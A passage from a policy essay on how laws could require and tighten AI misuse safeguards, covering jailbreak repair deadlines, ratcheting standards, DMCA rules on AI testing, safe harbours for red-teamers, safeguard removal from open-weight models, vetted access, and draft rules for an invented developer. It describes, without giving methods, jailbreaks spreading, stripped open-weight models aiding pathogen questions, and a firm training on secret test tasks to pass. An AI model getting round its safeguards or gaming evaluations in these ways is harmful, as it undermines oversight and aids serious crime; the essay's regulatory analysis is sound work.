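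R has to include the time before the developer learns of a bypass. If users share one for five days before then, a ten-day repair leaves the safeguard open a third of the time. Fixes for ordinary software take much longer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI's ability to find software flaws, examined 1,417 advisories from a programme that gives vendors 120 days to fix a reported flaw. Among the flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. An AI developer that took 100 days would leave its safeguard open 77% of the time. A temporary block within three days would reduce that to 9%, provided the block worked, so drafters should set the deadline for temporary blocks before they debate the pass mark.

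### Five ways to tighten a rule

| Method | What raises the level | Speed | Main weakness for AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated schedule | The calendar | Known years ahead | Lawmakers must guess how attacks and defences will develop |
| Best-performer floor | Results that leading firms have achieved | At each review | There are few firms, and leaders may hold back |
| "State of the art" | Better methods coming into use | Continuous | Firms may learn the level only from a court |
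| Amendable annex | A decision by the agency | Weeks or months | The agency may be slow or too close to industry |
| Trigger | A new bypass above a set severity | Days or weeks | Developers will dispute the score |

A dated schedule worked for Europe's road emissions tests because engineers could predict roughly how much better the measuring equipment would get. Improvements in AI safeguards are much harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute compared two systems released six months apart, and the first withstood attack for ten minutes while the second lasted more than seven hours. A schedule that started at ten minutes and doubled every six months would have required only 20 minutes from the second system.

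Dates are more useful for making the regulator act. The American law on toxic air pollutants, in the U.S. Code (2014), gave the Environmental Protection Agency two years to write standards for the first 40 types of industrial plant and ten years to write the rest. The agency must also review each standard at least every eight years, but it sometimes misses this deadline. EPA's *Risk and Technology Review*, updated in March 2026, lists a review for industrial cooling towers in 2006 and none since. An AI statute could specify a modest increase in the standard that takes effect automatically if the regulator misses a review.

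A standard can avoid the need for reviews by referring to the "state of the art", as European data protection law does. This works best as a supplement to a numerical minimum, because a developer can then be sure of at least part of what the law requires.

### Floors set by the best performers

The air pollution law also bases its minimum standard on what plants have already achieved. For existing plants, the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% in the industry, or by the best five plants if there are fewer than 30. A new plant must match the best similar plant. The agency can set a stricter limit after considering costs, but it can't set one below the minimum, even if most of the industry finds the minimum expensive to meet.

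This formula would need changes for AI because there are so few leading developers. If there were five, with safeguards that resist experts for 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60 hours, the best five would be the whole industry, and their average of 27 hours would fail three of them. A drafter could instead require the highest level that at least two unrelated developers have reached, here 40 hours, which would show that the level doesn't depend on one company's secret method. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard follows similar reasoning, as it relies on defences that several developers already run.

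Japan's Top Runner programme sets efficiency targets for cars, appliances and other products. The government bases each target on the most efficient product on the market, allows for likely technical progress, and sets a deadline three to ten years away. Each manufacturer must meet the target on average across its sales in that category. *Top Runner Approach for home appliances and equipment in Japan* (Kim, 2025) reports that the programme covers 32 products, and compares the expected efficiency gains with the results.

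| Product | Period | Expected gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger cars | 1995 to 2010 | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Refrigerators | 2005 to 2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% |
| Television sets | 2008 to 2012 | 37.0% | 60.6% |
| Routers | 2006 to 2010 | 16.3% | 40.9% |
| Small wall-mounted air conditioners | 2005 to 2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% |

Kim states that every category exceeded expectations, but air conditioners fell short. The other results are impressive, although some of the gains would have happened anyway, and beating a target by so much may mean it was too easy. APEC's *Household Appliances in Japan and the Philippines* adds that the programme encourages incremental improvements, and that the best product on sale may be a poor guide to what is technically and economically feasible.

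Air conditioners have been studied most closely. *Assessment of the Japanese Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (Arakawa and Akimoto, 2015) found that their efficiency improved by 0.9% a year in the decade before the programme, 3.4% a year under the first standard and 2.6% under the second. After each target date, the rate fell to 0.2% or less. The first standard had no statistically significant effect on prices, while the second raised them by about 19%. A regulator therefore cannot assume that the next tightening will raise prices as little as the last.

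Every AI model on sale that can do the harm should have to meet the minimum standard. Averaging compliance across sales would be a mistake. An efficient refrigerator makes up for the electricity that an inefficient one wastes, but a strong safeguard on one model doesn't make up for a weak safeguard on another, because attackers will choose the weaker model.

### Annexes and triggers

A legislature can put the numbers in a technical annex and let an agency amend it. The EU AI Act lets the Commission change the computing threshold for models with systemic risk in this way. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either body can extend that period by another three months.

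The statute should identify the harms and firms it covers, the kind of test and the maximum penalties. The annex can contain the pass marks, the tools testers may use and the limits on false refusals. This division lets the agency raise a pass mark from 40 expert hours to 60 without letting it extend a rule about ransomware to political speech.

Even three months is slow when a new bypass is spreading. A trigger lets the regulator act when a specified event occurs, such as a confirmed bypass with a high severity score. The affected developer would already have to repair its own model, and the trigger would also raise the requirement for other developers. For example, if the bypass worked on two developers' models, the regulator would add it to the secret test set within 14 days, and every covered developer would have to pass the enlarged test within another 30 days. The American catalogue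 of exploited software flaws creates new duties in much the same way.

A regulator could review the standard early for reasons other than the severity of a single bypass. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the Clymer paper, recommends a continuous signal of risk after release, for example from repeated testing or a bounty programme. The hypothetical developer in the Clymer paper buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. A regulator could treat such a fall as a reason for an early review, even if nobody had reported a bypass. To prevent constant changes, it could save less urgent additions for a quarterly update.

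### Why a firm may hold back

A rule that tightens when firms do well can discourage them from doing well. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Martin Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) analysed factories in planned economies, where a manager who beat one year's target received a bonus but faced a higher target the next year.

Suppose the law requires a developer's safeguard to resist experts for 40 hours. The developer could build one that lasts 80 hours for an extra $3 million a year. The stronger safeguard would bring in $4 million from security-conscious customers this year, but only $1 million next year, once rivals have caught up. If the regulator sets next year's requirement at whatever the developer achieves this year, a developer that builds the stronger safeguard gains $1 million this year and loses $2 million next year.

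| Decision this year | Gain this year | Effect on next year | Total compared with holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 40 hours | None | None | None |
| Reach 80 hours when its own result sets its next target | $1 million | −$2 million | −$1 million |
| Reach 80 hours when rivals' results set its next target | $1 million | None | $1 million |

The last row gives the usual remedy, which economists call yardstick competition. The developer's target may still rise next year, but holding back will not lower it, so the developer builds the stronger safeguard.

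Weitzman's model shows how strong the effect can be over many years. If the regulator adds a fraction λ of any overshoot to the next target, and the firm discounts future money at a yearly rate r, the share of the original incentive that remains is

r ÷ (r + λ)

With a discount rate of 10% and half of each overshoot added to the target, only about 17% of the incentive to exceed the target remains. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) examines a planner who does not know a firm's costs and cannot promise to ignore what the planner later learns about them. An efficient firm may then imitate an inefficient one to keep its future targets low. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty, because testers can measure the safeguard a developer has submitted but not the one it could have built.

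The pause in Japanese air conditioner improvements after each target date fits this theory but does not prove it. The main components were also approaching their technical limits, and manufacturers may have had no reason to go beyond the target.

Yardsticks work less well with only four or five developers, who may realise that they will all face easier targets if none improves much. A fixed minimum would limit how easy those targets could become. Giving each developer a different target based on its rivals would also look unfair, since the leader might get the easiest one. The American air pollution law has a useful compromise, which is to leave out of its 12% average any plants that only recently reached the lowest achievable emission rate, generally within the previous 18 to 30 months. An AI rule could similarly ignore a record result for a year, which would reward the leader and give testers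 time to check whether the new safeguard keeps working.

The same problem affects the search for bypasses, because a developer that finds and reports one may make its own next test harder. If the regulator adds the bypass to every developer's test and doesn't penalize the one that reported it, searching no longer puts that developer at a disadvantage.

### Objections to a moving standard

Developers could fairly complain that they cannot comply with a rule that keeps changing. The regulator can address much of this complaint by numbering each version, publishing its effective date, and never penalising a developer for failing a version not yet in force. Some uncertainty will remain, because a critical bypass may leave only days to respond, but developers will at least know the procedure and the deadline.

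A statute might also require compliance with "the latest version" of an industry standard, which would let a private body change the law. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down an act that let a majority of coal producers and miners set conditions for the rest. American federal agencies incorporate private standards one edition at a time, and a later edition has no legal force until the agency adopts it. An AI regulator could adopt new editions the same way, with a short consultation. It should also insist that the standard be free for the public to read, since developers and researchers need to read the rules that bind them.

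Tightening the standard costs small firms proportionally more than large ones. The air pollution law lets the agency distinguish between plants by size and require only generally available methods from smaller ones. Doing the same for AI would be risky if a small company's model could give as much help with a weapon as a large company's. It would be safer to give small firms extra time, free access to the regulator's tests and affordable licences for other developers' filters than to lower the pass mark for them. The rule shouldn't cover firms whose models cannot do serious harm.

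Repeated fixes may also make a model less useful. If each fix blocks another 0.1% of harmless requests and the developer makes nine fixes a year, the model will refuse an extra 0.9% of those requests after a year. The limit on false refusals should therefore apply after every tightening, with a brief exemption for emergency blocks. The regulator could also wait to raise the pass mark until at least one product has met both the new mark and the false-refusal limit in the same test. Anthropic's update to its biology safeguards suggests that developers can often make a broad filter more precise if they have a reason to.

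Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, is harder to prevent. *Japan's Top Runner Programme* reports that manufacturers strongly support the scheme, partly because they help to set the targets, and that the government has never had to take enforcement action. That may reflect good cooperation, lenient targets or both. Still, Japan's earlier standards were worse. Arakawa and Akimoto describe them as seldom revised and mostly negotiated with industry. Basing targets on the best product's measured performance leaves less to negotiate, although manufacturers can still argue over the adjustments.

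Outsiders need a way to force a decision. Under the US Clean Air Act, anyone may petition the agency to add a pollutant to its list or remove one. The agency must publish a reasoned answer within 18 months and may not deny a petition solely because it lacks time or resources. For AI, researchers could petition to add a type of attack to the test, and businesses could petition to remove a requirement that blocks legitimate work. A sensible deadline for answering these petitions would be closer to 30 days.

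### When a standard should loosen or lapse

Regulators sometimes find that a limit was too strict. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants for Major Sources* (2022) revised 34 limits for industrial boilers and heaters, making 28 of them tighter and six looser. An AI regulator should also be free to relax a pass mark if better measurements show that the old test overstated the danger, or if no developer can meet the mark without making its product refuse too many harmless requests. In the second case, the regulator may have to restrict who can use the most dangerous functions. A high failure rate alone is not a sufficient reason to loosen the rule, because developers may not have tried hard enough to meet it.

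A requirement should end when it no longer prevents harm. For cancer-causing pollutants, the American law lets the agency remove a type of plant from its list if no plant of that type creates a lifetime cancer risk above one in a million for the most exposed person. The corresponding test for AI would be whether the model, with all its safeguards off, gives an attacker meaningful help beyond what openly available tools provide. If it does not, the safeguard mainly inconveniences honest users. The agency should check each harm separately, since a model may add nothing to ordinary hacking tools but still help with a pathogen.

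Emergency requirements should lapse, perhaps after 90 days, unless the agency confirms them and publishes its reasons. The ordinary minimum should stay in force until the agency replaces it. If it expired whenever a review was late, developers who wanted a weaker rule would only have to delay the review.

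## Choosing whom the rule binds: developers, users and makers of bypass tools

A standard works only if it binds someone who can meet it. Several parties can affect whether a user does harm with an AI model, and each controls something different.

| Party | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a hosted model | Repeat use of a known bypass, because one repair protects every user | Misuse of other companies' models |
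| Developer of an open-weight model | Release of a model that is too dangerous without its safeguards | Almost anything after release |
| Firm that deploys someone else's model | Misuse by its own customers, through narrow settings and closed accounts | Faults in the model's training |
| User | His or her own misuse | Misuse by anyone else |
| Supplier of a bypass | Sales, updates and support | Copying of a method already in circulation |
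| Host of a modified model | Easy public access to it | Use of private copies |

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, argues that current law leaves large developers far too free to pass liability on to the firms that deploy their models. The committee wants responsibility to sit with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

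A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on a developer's model can restrict the chatbot to banking questions and notice a customer who sends hundreds of strange requests, but it can't retrain the model. A statute could give each firm a duty for the parts it controls, and void any contract term that passes the developer's duty to the bank.

Criminal law can also bind users within its reach. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), another parliamentary report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists "criminalising misuse of models for harm" among five approaches that it thinks Britain may need to combine. Harm is a better target than bypass, because an offence of bypassing a safeguard would cover a pupil who talks a homework tutor into giving the answer and a researcher who reports the fault. An offence of using a model with intent to cause serious harm would cover neither.

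### A law against tools: DMCA section 1201

The best-known American law against bypass tools is section 1201 of the copyright statute, which Congress added in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). It bans circumventing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. It separately bans making or supplying tools for doing so. A tool is illegal if its maker designed it primarily for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for circumvention. Someone who breaks either ban wilfully and for profit faces up to five years in prison for a first offence.

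Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. According to the Federal Register (2024), applicants must show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses over the next three years. In the 2024 round the Office received 38 petitions to renew exemptions and 11 for new or wider ones.

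These temporary exemptions allow people to circumvent protections but not to supply the tools for doing so. A person with a print disability may unlock an e-book so that software can read it aloud, but the exemption does not allow anyone to sell her the program that unlocks it. A similar gap in an AI law would severely hinder testing. Microsoft, for example, publishes PyRIT, a free toolkit for attacking AI systems to find their faults. Because it was designed for attacks, a ban modelled on section 1201 could cover it even if every user were a tester.

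The ban has also been weak against tools that people can copy. In 2000 film studios won a court order against the hacker magazine *2600*, which had published DeCSS, a short program for unlocking DVDs. An appeals court upheld the order the next year, but by then copies had spread around the world. A jailbreak prompt is even easier to copy, and an American court might well treat it as protected speech. The appeals court accepted that code is speech, but upheld the ban because it was aimed at what the code did. A prompt in plain English also does something when a user sends it to a model, so a court could rule either way.

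A narrower rule would avoid some of this trouble. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a tool intending that it be used for hacking, or believing that it is likely to be. A similar clause for AI could punish anyone who sells a working bypass believing that buyers will probably use it for serious crime. It would cover a paid service for ransomware gangs, much as the Clean Air Act covers sellers of parts that defeat emissions controls, but not someone who writes a research tool.

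### The 2024 request to exempt AI testing

In the 2024 round, researchers and industry groups asked for an exemption for "trustworthiness" research on generative AI. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that this included research on biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output. Testers had described account requirements, limits on the number of requests, and the safeguards themselves as barriers.

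The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian followed her advice. Her main reason, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), was that an exemption would not help, because companies can stop this research without section 1201. They suspend accounts, restrict purchases and change a model while someone is testing it. She also doubted that the testers were circumventing anything in the legal sense, because they logged in with valid credentials. Most district courts have held that this is not circumvention, even when the company has not authorised it. It was also unclear which copyrighted work a user reached by getting past a safeguard.

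The applicants had tried to reassure opponents by limiting their proposal to tests that the system's owner or operator had authorised. Perlmutter pointed out that a tester with permission doesn't need an exemption. But she accepted that, if the testers had otherwise made their case, all four factors that American courts use to judge fair use would have favoured them.

The Office took no position on whether the research was desirable. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes its official Suzy Wilson as saying, "It simply is not within the scope of 1201." Perlmutter suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to act. NTIA, the Commerce Department telecommunications agency that the Office must consult, had supported enabling the research.

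Perlmutter concluded that ordinary jailbreaking does not circumvent a lock in the sense of section 1201. If she is right, testers don't need the exemption they were refused. But she reached that view on what she called a thin record, and a court could disagree.

The next round is under way, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports 43 renewal petitions and ten classes of proposed new or expanded exemptions. Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026, and opponents by 22 February 2027. The overview doesn't mention AI testing, though it describes few of the classes. Any exemption from this round would run from October 2027 to October 2030 but would still not stop a company from closing a tester's account.

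### A safe harbour for good-faith testers

Account closures already affect which models researchers study. One paper that the applicants cited found that independent testing was concentrated on Meta's open models, because nobody can ban a researcher from a model she runs on her own computer. As a result, the hosted models that most people use get less outside scrutiny.

American prosecutors have had a partial safe harbour since May 2022, when the Justice Department told them not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy defines good faith by how researchers behave, requiring them to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to improve security. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. A statute for AI testers should go further in these respects:

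- It should protect anyone who tests in good faith, whether a student or a company. Besides limiting the harmful output they extract, testers should attack only the model, leave other people's systems and data alone, and never demand payment for silence.
- It should block lawsuits over breach of the terms of use, as well as claims under hacking and circumvention law. People who make tools for such testing need the same protection.
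- A developer should not be able to close an account solely because of protected testing. If its automatic monitoring does so, it should restore the account within a few days of receiving the tester's report.
- No confidentiality agreement should stop a tester from telling the regulator, or another developer whose model has the same fault. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want exceptions of this kind, along with the right to describe the work in general terms after a fix.

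Developers could object that every attacker would claim to be a tester. Registering test accounts in advance would help, but a developer might then give those accounts stronger safeguards than the public gets, so testers also need to be able to use ordinary accounts. Unregistered testers could keep a dated log of their tests, and the rule could withdraw protection from any who used the harmful output or passed it on.

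Some tests should require permission. In November 2025 the British government proposed to let authorised bodies check whether AI models can produce child sexual abuse images, which are otherwise illegal to make even for a test. Confirming that a model's instructions for a biological weapon would work should require similar control. But anyone should still be able to report a jailbreak. The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would accredit everyone who submits one. If it turned away people without accreditation, someone who found a dangerous jailbreak by chance would again have nowhere to send it.

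### What happened when OxyContin became harder to crush

Even a perfect repair may only send a determined user elsewhere, which is called displacement. Economists have studied an unusually clear case of it involving OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller. Many people misused it by crushing the pills, which released the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced the pills with a version that was much harder to crush. This in effect strengthened the safeguard on one product and left the alternatives, including heroin, unchanged.

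American heroin deaths rose from about 3,000 in 2010 to about 10,600 in 2014. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula, 2018) compared states to test whether the reformulation of OxyContin was responsible. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in the states where surveys had found OxyContin misuse to be most common before the change, and they did. The researchers allowed for differences in the misuse of other painkillers, so the pattern does not simply reflect which states had more drug problems in general. They estimated that the reformulation explained up to 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths.

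William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power (2019) found in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb the following month. Heroin deaths climbed faster in areas where people had previously had more access to both opioids and heroin. The study found that combined deaths from the two did not fall, because there was one more heroin death for each opioid death that the reformulated pill prevented.

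Neither study followed individual people. Other things changed at about the same time, including a crackdown on Florida clinics that sold painkillers freely and a growing supply of cheap heroin. A nationwide increase in supply can't easily explain why the rise was greatest in states with the most OxyContin misuse, but it may have made switching easier. Some evidence about individuals comes from Theodore Cicero, Matthew Ellis and Hilary Surratt (2012), who surveyed patients entering treatment for opioid abuse. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6% to 12.8% after the change. Of 103 patients interviewed in more depth, 66% had switched to another opioid, most often heroin, and 24% had found a way to defeat the new pill. People in treatment are not typical of everyone who misused the drug.

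Together, the studies provide strong evidence that many users moved to heroin and that the resulting deaths cancelled much or all of the early benefit. The 80% figure is less certain and should be read as an upper estimate. The studies also provide little evidence about people whom the new pill deterred from ever misusing OxyContin, although Powell and Pacula later found that overdose deaths were still growing faster in the most affected states years afterwards.

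### Where blocked AI users can go

The same reasoning gives a drafter a way to estimate the net benefit of a stricter safeguard. Of the misuse that the safeguard blocks, let m be the share that succeeds somewhere else instead, and h the harm of each such success compared with the original. The share of harm that the rule really prevents is

1 − m × h

If half the blocked misuse succeeds elsewhere and does 60% as much harm there, the rule prevents 70% of the harm it appears to prevent. If that half does twice as much harm elsewhere, the rule prevents none. Evans and colleagues found something close to the second case for deaths.

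AI differs from opioids in ways that affect both numbers. Most people who misuse a chatbot are not addicted to it, and a bored teenager may give up after a refusal, though a ransomware gang won't. Heroin was more dangerous than the pills it replaced, whereas a criminal who leaves the best hosted model usually gets a less capable one. However, he may escape the monitoring that could have identified him, which raises h.

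Users blocked by one hosted model can most easily switch to another. In FAR.AI's tests, finding a universal jailbreak at random cost at least 200 times as much for the strongest models as for the weakest. A strict order against one company would therefore move some misuse to its rivals. A common minimum standard for every hosted model that can do the same harm would prevent much of this, except where users can reach a foreign service or appear to be abroad. The rise in VPN use in Britain suggests that many users will make themselves appear to be abroad.

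Open-weight models are a more lasting alternative. In November 2025 an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put them less than a year behind the leading closed models. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, has since found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months.

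A safeguard on a hosted model may therefore delay a capable attacker by only about half a year. The value of that delay depends on how defenders use it. Six months is long enough to repair many software flaws that a new model can find, but far too short to develop and stockpile a vaccine. AISI's figures apply only to cyber abilities, and the gap in biology could be wider or narrower.

### Rules for a release that nobody can undo

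NTIA explained in an earlier analysis that removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes far less money and skill than training a new one. The authorities may never learn of the removal unless the person who did it uploads the modified model. Tech Policy Press reports that removal sometimes takes minutes, and describes a Chinese model that, with its safeguards removed, answered a question about how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic.

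Criminals will modify an open-weight model before using it, so safety tests should cover a modified version as well as the one regulators would normally test. The developer, or an outside tester, should remove the safeguards, retrain the model for the dangerous task as a well-funded attacker might, and measure how much it helps beyond tools already available. If it helps a great deal, strong refusals in the original version will not make the release safe.

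*Guardrails for growth* lists ten gaps in British AI law, including insufficient safeguards for irreversible release, and calls for stronger safeguards. The Commons committee also found that the government lacked powers to see safety evidence before a release or to stop the release. These gaps matter more for an open-weight model, because a regulator cannot reverse the release once the weights are published. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, in which developers may open a model further as they show that doing so is safe. A developer could, for instance, host a model for six months, study how people misuse it, and only then publish the weights.

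Removing dangerous material from the training data may give some protection that survives release, because the model never learns that material. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models and found it effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable" when someone retrains the model. A rule could count such filtering as a safeguard only if the protection survived the retraining test.

There are good arguments against making the requirements too strict. Researchers, hospitals and small companies use open-weight models because they can inspect them and keep their data on their own systems, and defenders use them too. One country's restrictions also have limited reach. As the Commons committee notes, American and Chinese companies make most of the advanced models. A rule that stopped a British developer from releasing a model no better than a Chinese one already on the internet would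 burden the developer and prevent almost no harm.

After release, the remaining options are limited. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For a safeguard rule, plausible chokepoints are the websites that distribute models and the cloud companies that run them. The rule could require them to remove, on notice, any modified model that a regulator has found to give serious help with a listed harm. A ban on every "uncensored" model would go too far, since many are weak and researchers use them to test other systems. Removal would not reach private copies, but it would make models stripped of their safeguards harder for people with little skill to find.

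### Vetted access and its price

Vetted access can keep honest users from leaving for an unfiltered model by giving them fewer restrictions once they have shown who they are and what they do. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to trusted partners. Since February 2026, OpenAI has run Trusted Access for Cyber, in which individuals verify their identity and companies apply on behalf of whole teams.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for access to penetration-testing functions, and 100 of them are criminals. A check admits 90% of the honest applicants and 10% of the criminals. The approved group has 8,910 honest users and 10 criminals, so the share of criminals falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the developer can safely relax its filters for that group. But the check also turns away 990 honest people. They are likely to be freelancers, students and researchers in poor countries, who have fewer documents to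 show than a bank's employees.

Knowing who a user is proves little about what they intend to do. A criminal may have a genuine passport, and an approved user may sell or lose an account. Developers therefore still have to monitor vetted accounts and limit each one to the functions its owner needs. Determined outsiders may also recreate a restricted tool. In October 2026, AISI reported testing whether AI coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from published papers. If they can, controls on the original tools would protect much less.

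Privacy is the most serious objection to identity checks. A journalist or an abuse victim may have good reason to ask a chatbot about surveillance software without giving anyone a passport, and stored documents can be stolen, as ID photos were from Discord's supplier. A statute can reduce the risk by requiring checks only for the most dangerous functions. An independent verifier could confirm to the developer that someone is a licensed professional without passing on their name, then replace the documents with an encrypted record that could be opened only under a court order.

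The rule also needs to limit how long approval takes. A hospital's security team in the middle of a ransomware attack can't wait three weeks. The rule could require a decision within five working days, and a provisional one within hours for a declared emergency. It could also require written reasons for any refusal and an appeal to someone outside the company, because a developer that also sells security services should not be the only judge of which rival firms may use its best model.

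## One safeguard, three draft rules: a worked comparison

The drafts below bind the developer of a hosted model, an invented company called Larkfield. All the numbers in them are illustrative.

Larkfield sells access to a general-purpose model that programs well enough to speed up an experienced attacker. A filter reads every request and answer and blocks serious cyber misuse. On 1 January ten outside experts attack the safeguard for a combined 400 hours without defeating it. The model refuses 3% of legitimate requests from security professionals.

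All three drafts define "serious cyber misuse" as obtaining working code or specific instructions for ransomware, self-spreading malware, or the sabotage of power, water, transport or medical systems. These categories come from the list of uses that Anthropic prohibits on Fable 5. The full list also includes ways of hiding from security software, which Anthropic acknowledges defenders regularly use too. A company can adjust its list if it causes problems, but a statute is harder to change, so the drafts cover only the clearest cases.

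### The three drafts

| Part | Prescriptive | Performance-based | Ratcheting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | A "filter" is software that reads every request and answer and withholds serious cyber misuse. | Testers "defeat" a safeguard when one method obtains serious cyber misuse on at least 75% of 50 test tasks. | "Defeat" has the same meaning. The "current version" is the regulator's latest numbered test. |
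| Duty | The provider shall run a filter and train it on every bypass in the regulator's yearly list. | The provider shall offer only a model that passes the test. | The provider shall offer only a model that passes the current version. |
| Test | Each January an inspector checks that the filter is running, covers the listed bypasses and stops 20 published sample requests. | Each January ten outside experts attack for 40 hours each, and none may defeat the safeguard. It may refuse at most 5% of harmless security requests. The tasks are secret and stay the same. | The same test takes place each January and July, with half the tasks replaced. The regulator raises the hours to the highest level that two unrelated developers have reached. |
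| Deadline | 30 days after each list | 30 days after a failed test | 30 days after a failed test, or 60 days after the hours rise. If a bypass is spreading, the regulator adds it to the test within 14 days and the provider has 30 more to pass. |
| Sanction | $100,000 for each day that a measure is missing | $100,000 for each day on sale after the deadline | $100,000 for each day on sale after the deadline |

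The 75% cut-off comes from FAR.AI. The daily fine is the same in each draft, so any difference in the results comes from the duties. The ratcheting draft keeps half of the old tasks so that each version can be compared with the next, a choice that matters more than it appears to.

### Five events

Each event below happens separately on 1 March, and Larkfield does only what the law requires. The table gives the longest time the draft lets the problem continue.

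| Event | Draft | Who notices | What the rule demands | How long users stay exposed | Can anyone prove a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new bypass spreads online | Prescriptive | The regulator, when it compiles its list | Training on the bypass after the January list | 11 months | Yes, after the deadline |
| | Performance-based | The testers, in January | A repair and a passed retest | 11 months | Yes, after the deadline |
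| | Ratcheting | The regulator, from reports | A pass on the enlarged test | 44 days after the regulator confirms the bypass | Yes, after the deadline |
| Larkfield trains on the test set | All three | Probably nobody | Nothing | No limit | No |
| An update doubles false refusals to 6% | Prescriptive | Users | Nothing | No limit | No |
| | Performance-based | Users, then the testers in January | A return to 5% or less | 11 months | Yes, after the deadline |
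| | Ratcheting | Users, then the testers in July | A return to 5% or less | 5 months | Yes, after the deadline |
| A rival releases a defence that lasts 1,000 expert hours | Prescriptive | Customers, perhaps | Nothing | No limit | No |
| | Performance-based | Customers, perhaps | Nothing | No limit | No |
| | Ratcheting | The regulator, when it tests the rival | A match, once a second developer has reached that level | Until 60 days after the next version | Yes, after the deadline |
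| Blocked users move to an open-weight model | All three | Probably nobody until an attack | Nothing | No limit | No |

### Where the drafts differ most

When a bypass spreads, the prescriptive and performance-based drafts both leave users exposed for 11 months, because neither responds to a new bypass until January. The ratcheting draft is much faster only because an event can trigger it. If the regulator updated the prescriptive draft's list every week, Larkfield would have to cover a new bypass within 37 days, a week sooner than under the ratcheting draft. For known bypasses, how often the regulator can add a duty matters more than the form of the rule.

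Only the ratcheting draft responds to the rival's defence, and its 60-day deadline may be impossible to meet. Timm and colleagues think the most robust safeguards they tested came from more than a year of repeated improvement. Larkfield could probably patch one bypass in a few weeks, but it might have to rebuild the whole system to go from 400 hours to 1,000. A rule therefore needs a short deadline for repairs and a much longer one for meeting a higher pass mark.

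The prescriptive draft could even slow the improvement. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's internal activity as well as its text, since this can be harder to bypass. If Larkfield found that such a monitor worked better than its text filter, it would still have to pay for the filter.

The drafts also treat false refusals very differently. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco's security research group Talos, that restrictive models hamper security teams responding to an attack. Those teams cannot wait five months for a correction, let alone eleven. Market pressure may not help them either, because a developer may over-block on purpose. Anthropic knew before it released Fable 5 that its biology filter would frustrate many legitimate users, and accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. That may have been the right decision, but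 the prescriptive draft would let a company make such a decision permanent without justifying it to anyone.

### The two events that none of the drafts handles

The testers send the test tasks to Larkfield's own servers, so Larkfield can get them without a leak. After January it can find all 50 in its logs and train the filter to recognise them in any wording. Under the performance-based draft, the testers use the same tasks again the following year, so Larkfield passes.

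The ratcheting draft replaces 25 of the tasks in July. Suppose an expert finds a method that works on every new task but on none of the old ones. The method succeeds on 25 of 50 tasks, or 50%, which is below the 75% cut-off, so Larkfield passes again. Larkfield can then collect the new tasks from its logs and do the same before the next test. The regulator could prevent this by scoring the unseen tasks separately.

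A filter's accuracy on published prompts can greatly overstate its accuracy on new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested several filter models on 1,300 published prompts and 145 newly written ones. The best performer on the published prompts, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of them correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The new prompts were subtler, so the drop does not prove that anyone trained the model on the published ones. But Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points, which suggests that the new prompts' difficulty does not fully explain Qwen3Guard-8B's drop.

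None of the drafts can do much about users who leave for an open-weight model. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at rates of 98% to 100% in every area tested. A public jailbreak written for its predecessor still worked without changes.

Honest users may lose more than attackers by switching to open-weight models. *SoK* puts these models 10 to 12 months behind the first system to reach the same level at repairing software flaws and checking the repairs. The UK AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for cyber tasks in general. The comparison is rough, because the two gaps were measured differently and the longer one rests on inferred and benchmark results, but it is another reason to limit false refusals.

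### A fourth draft

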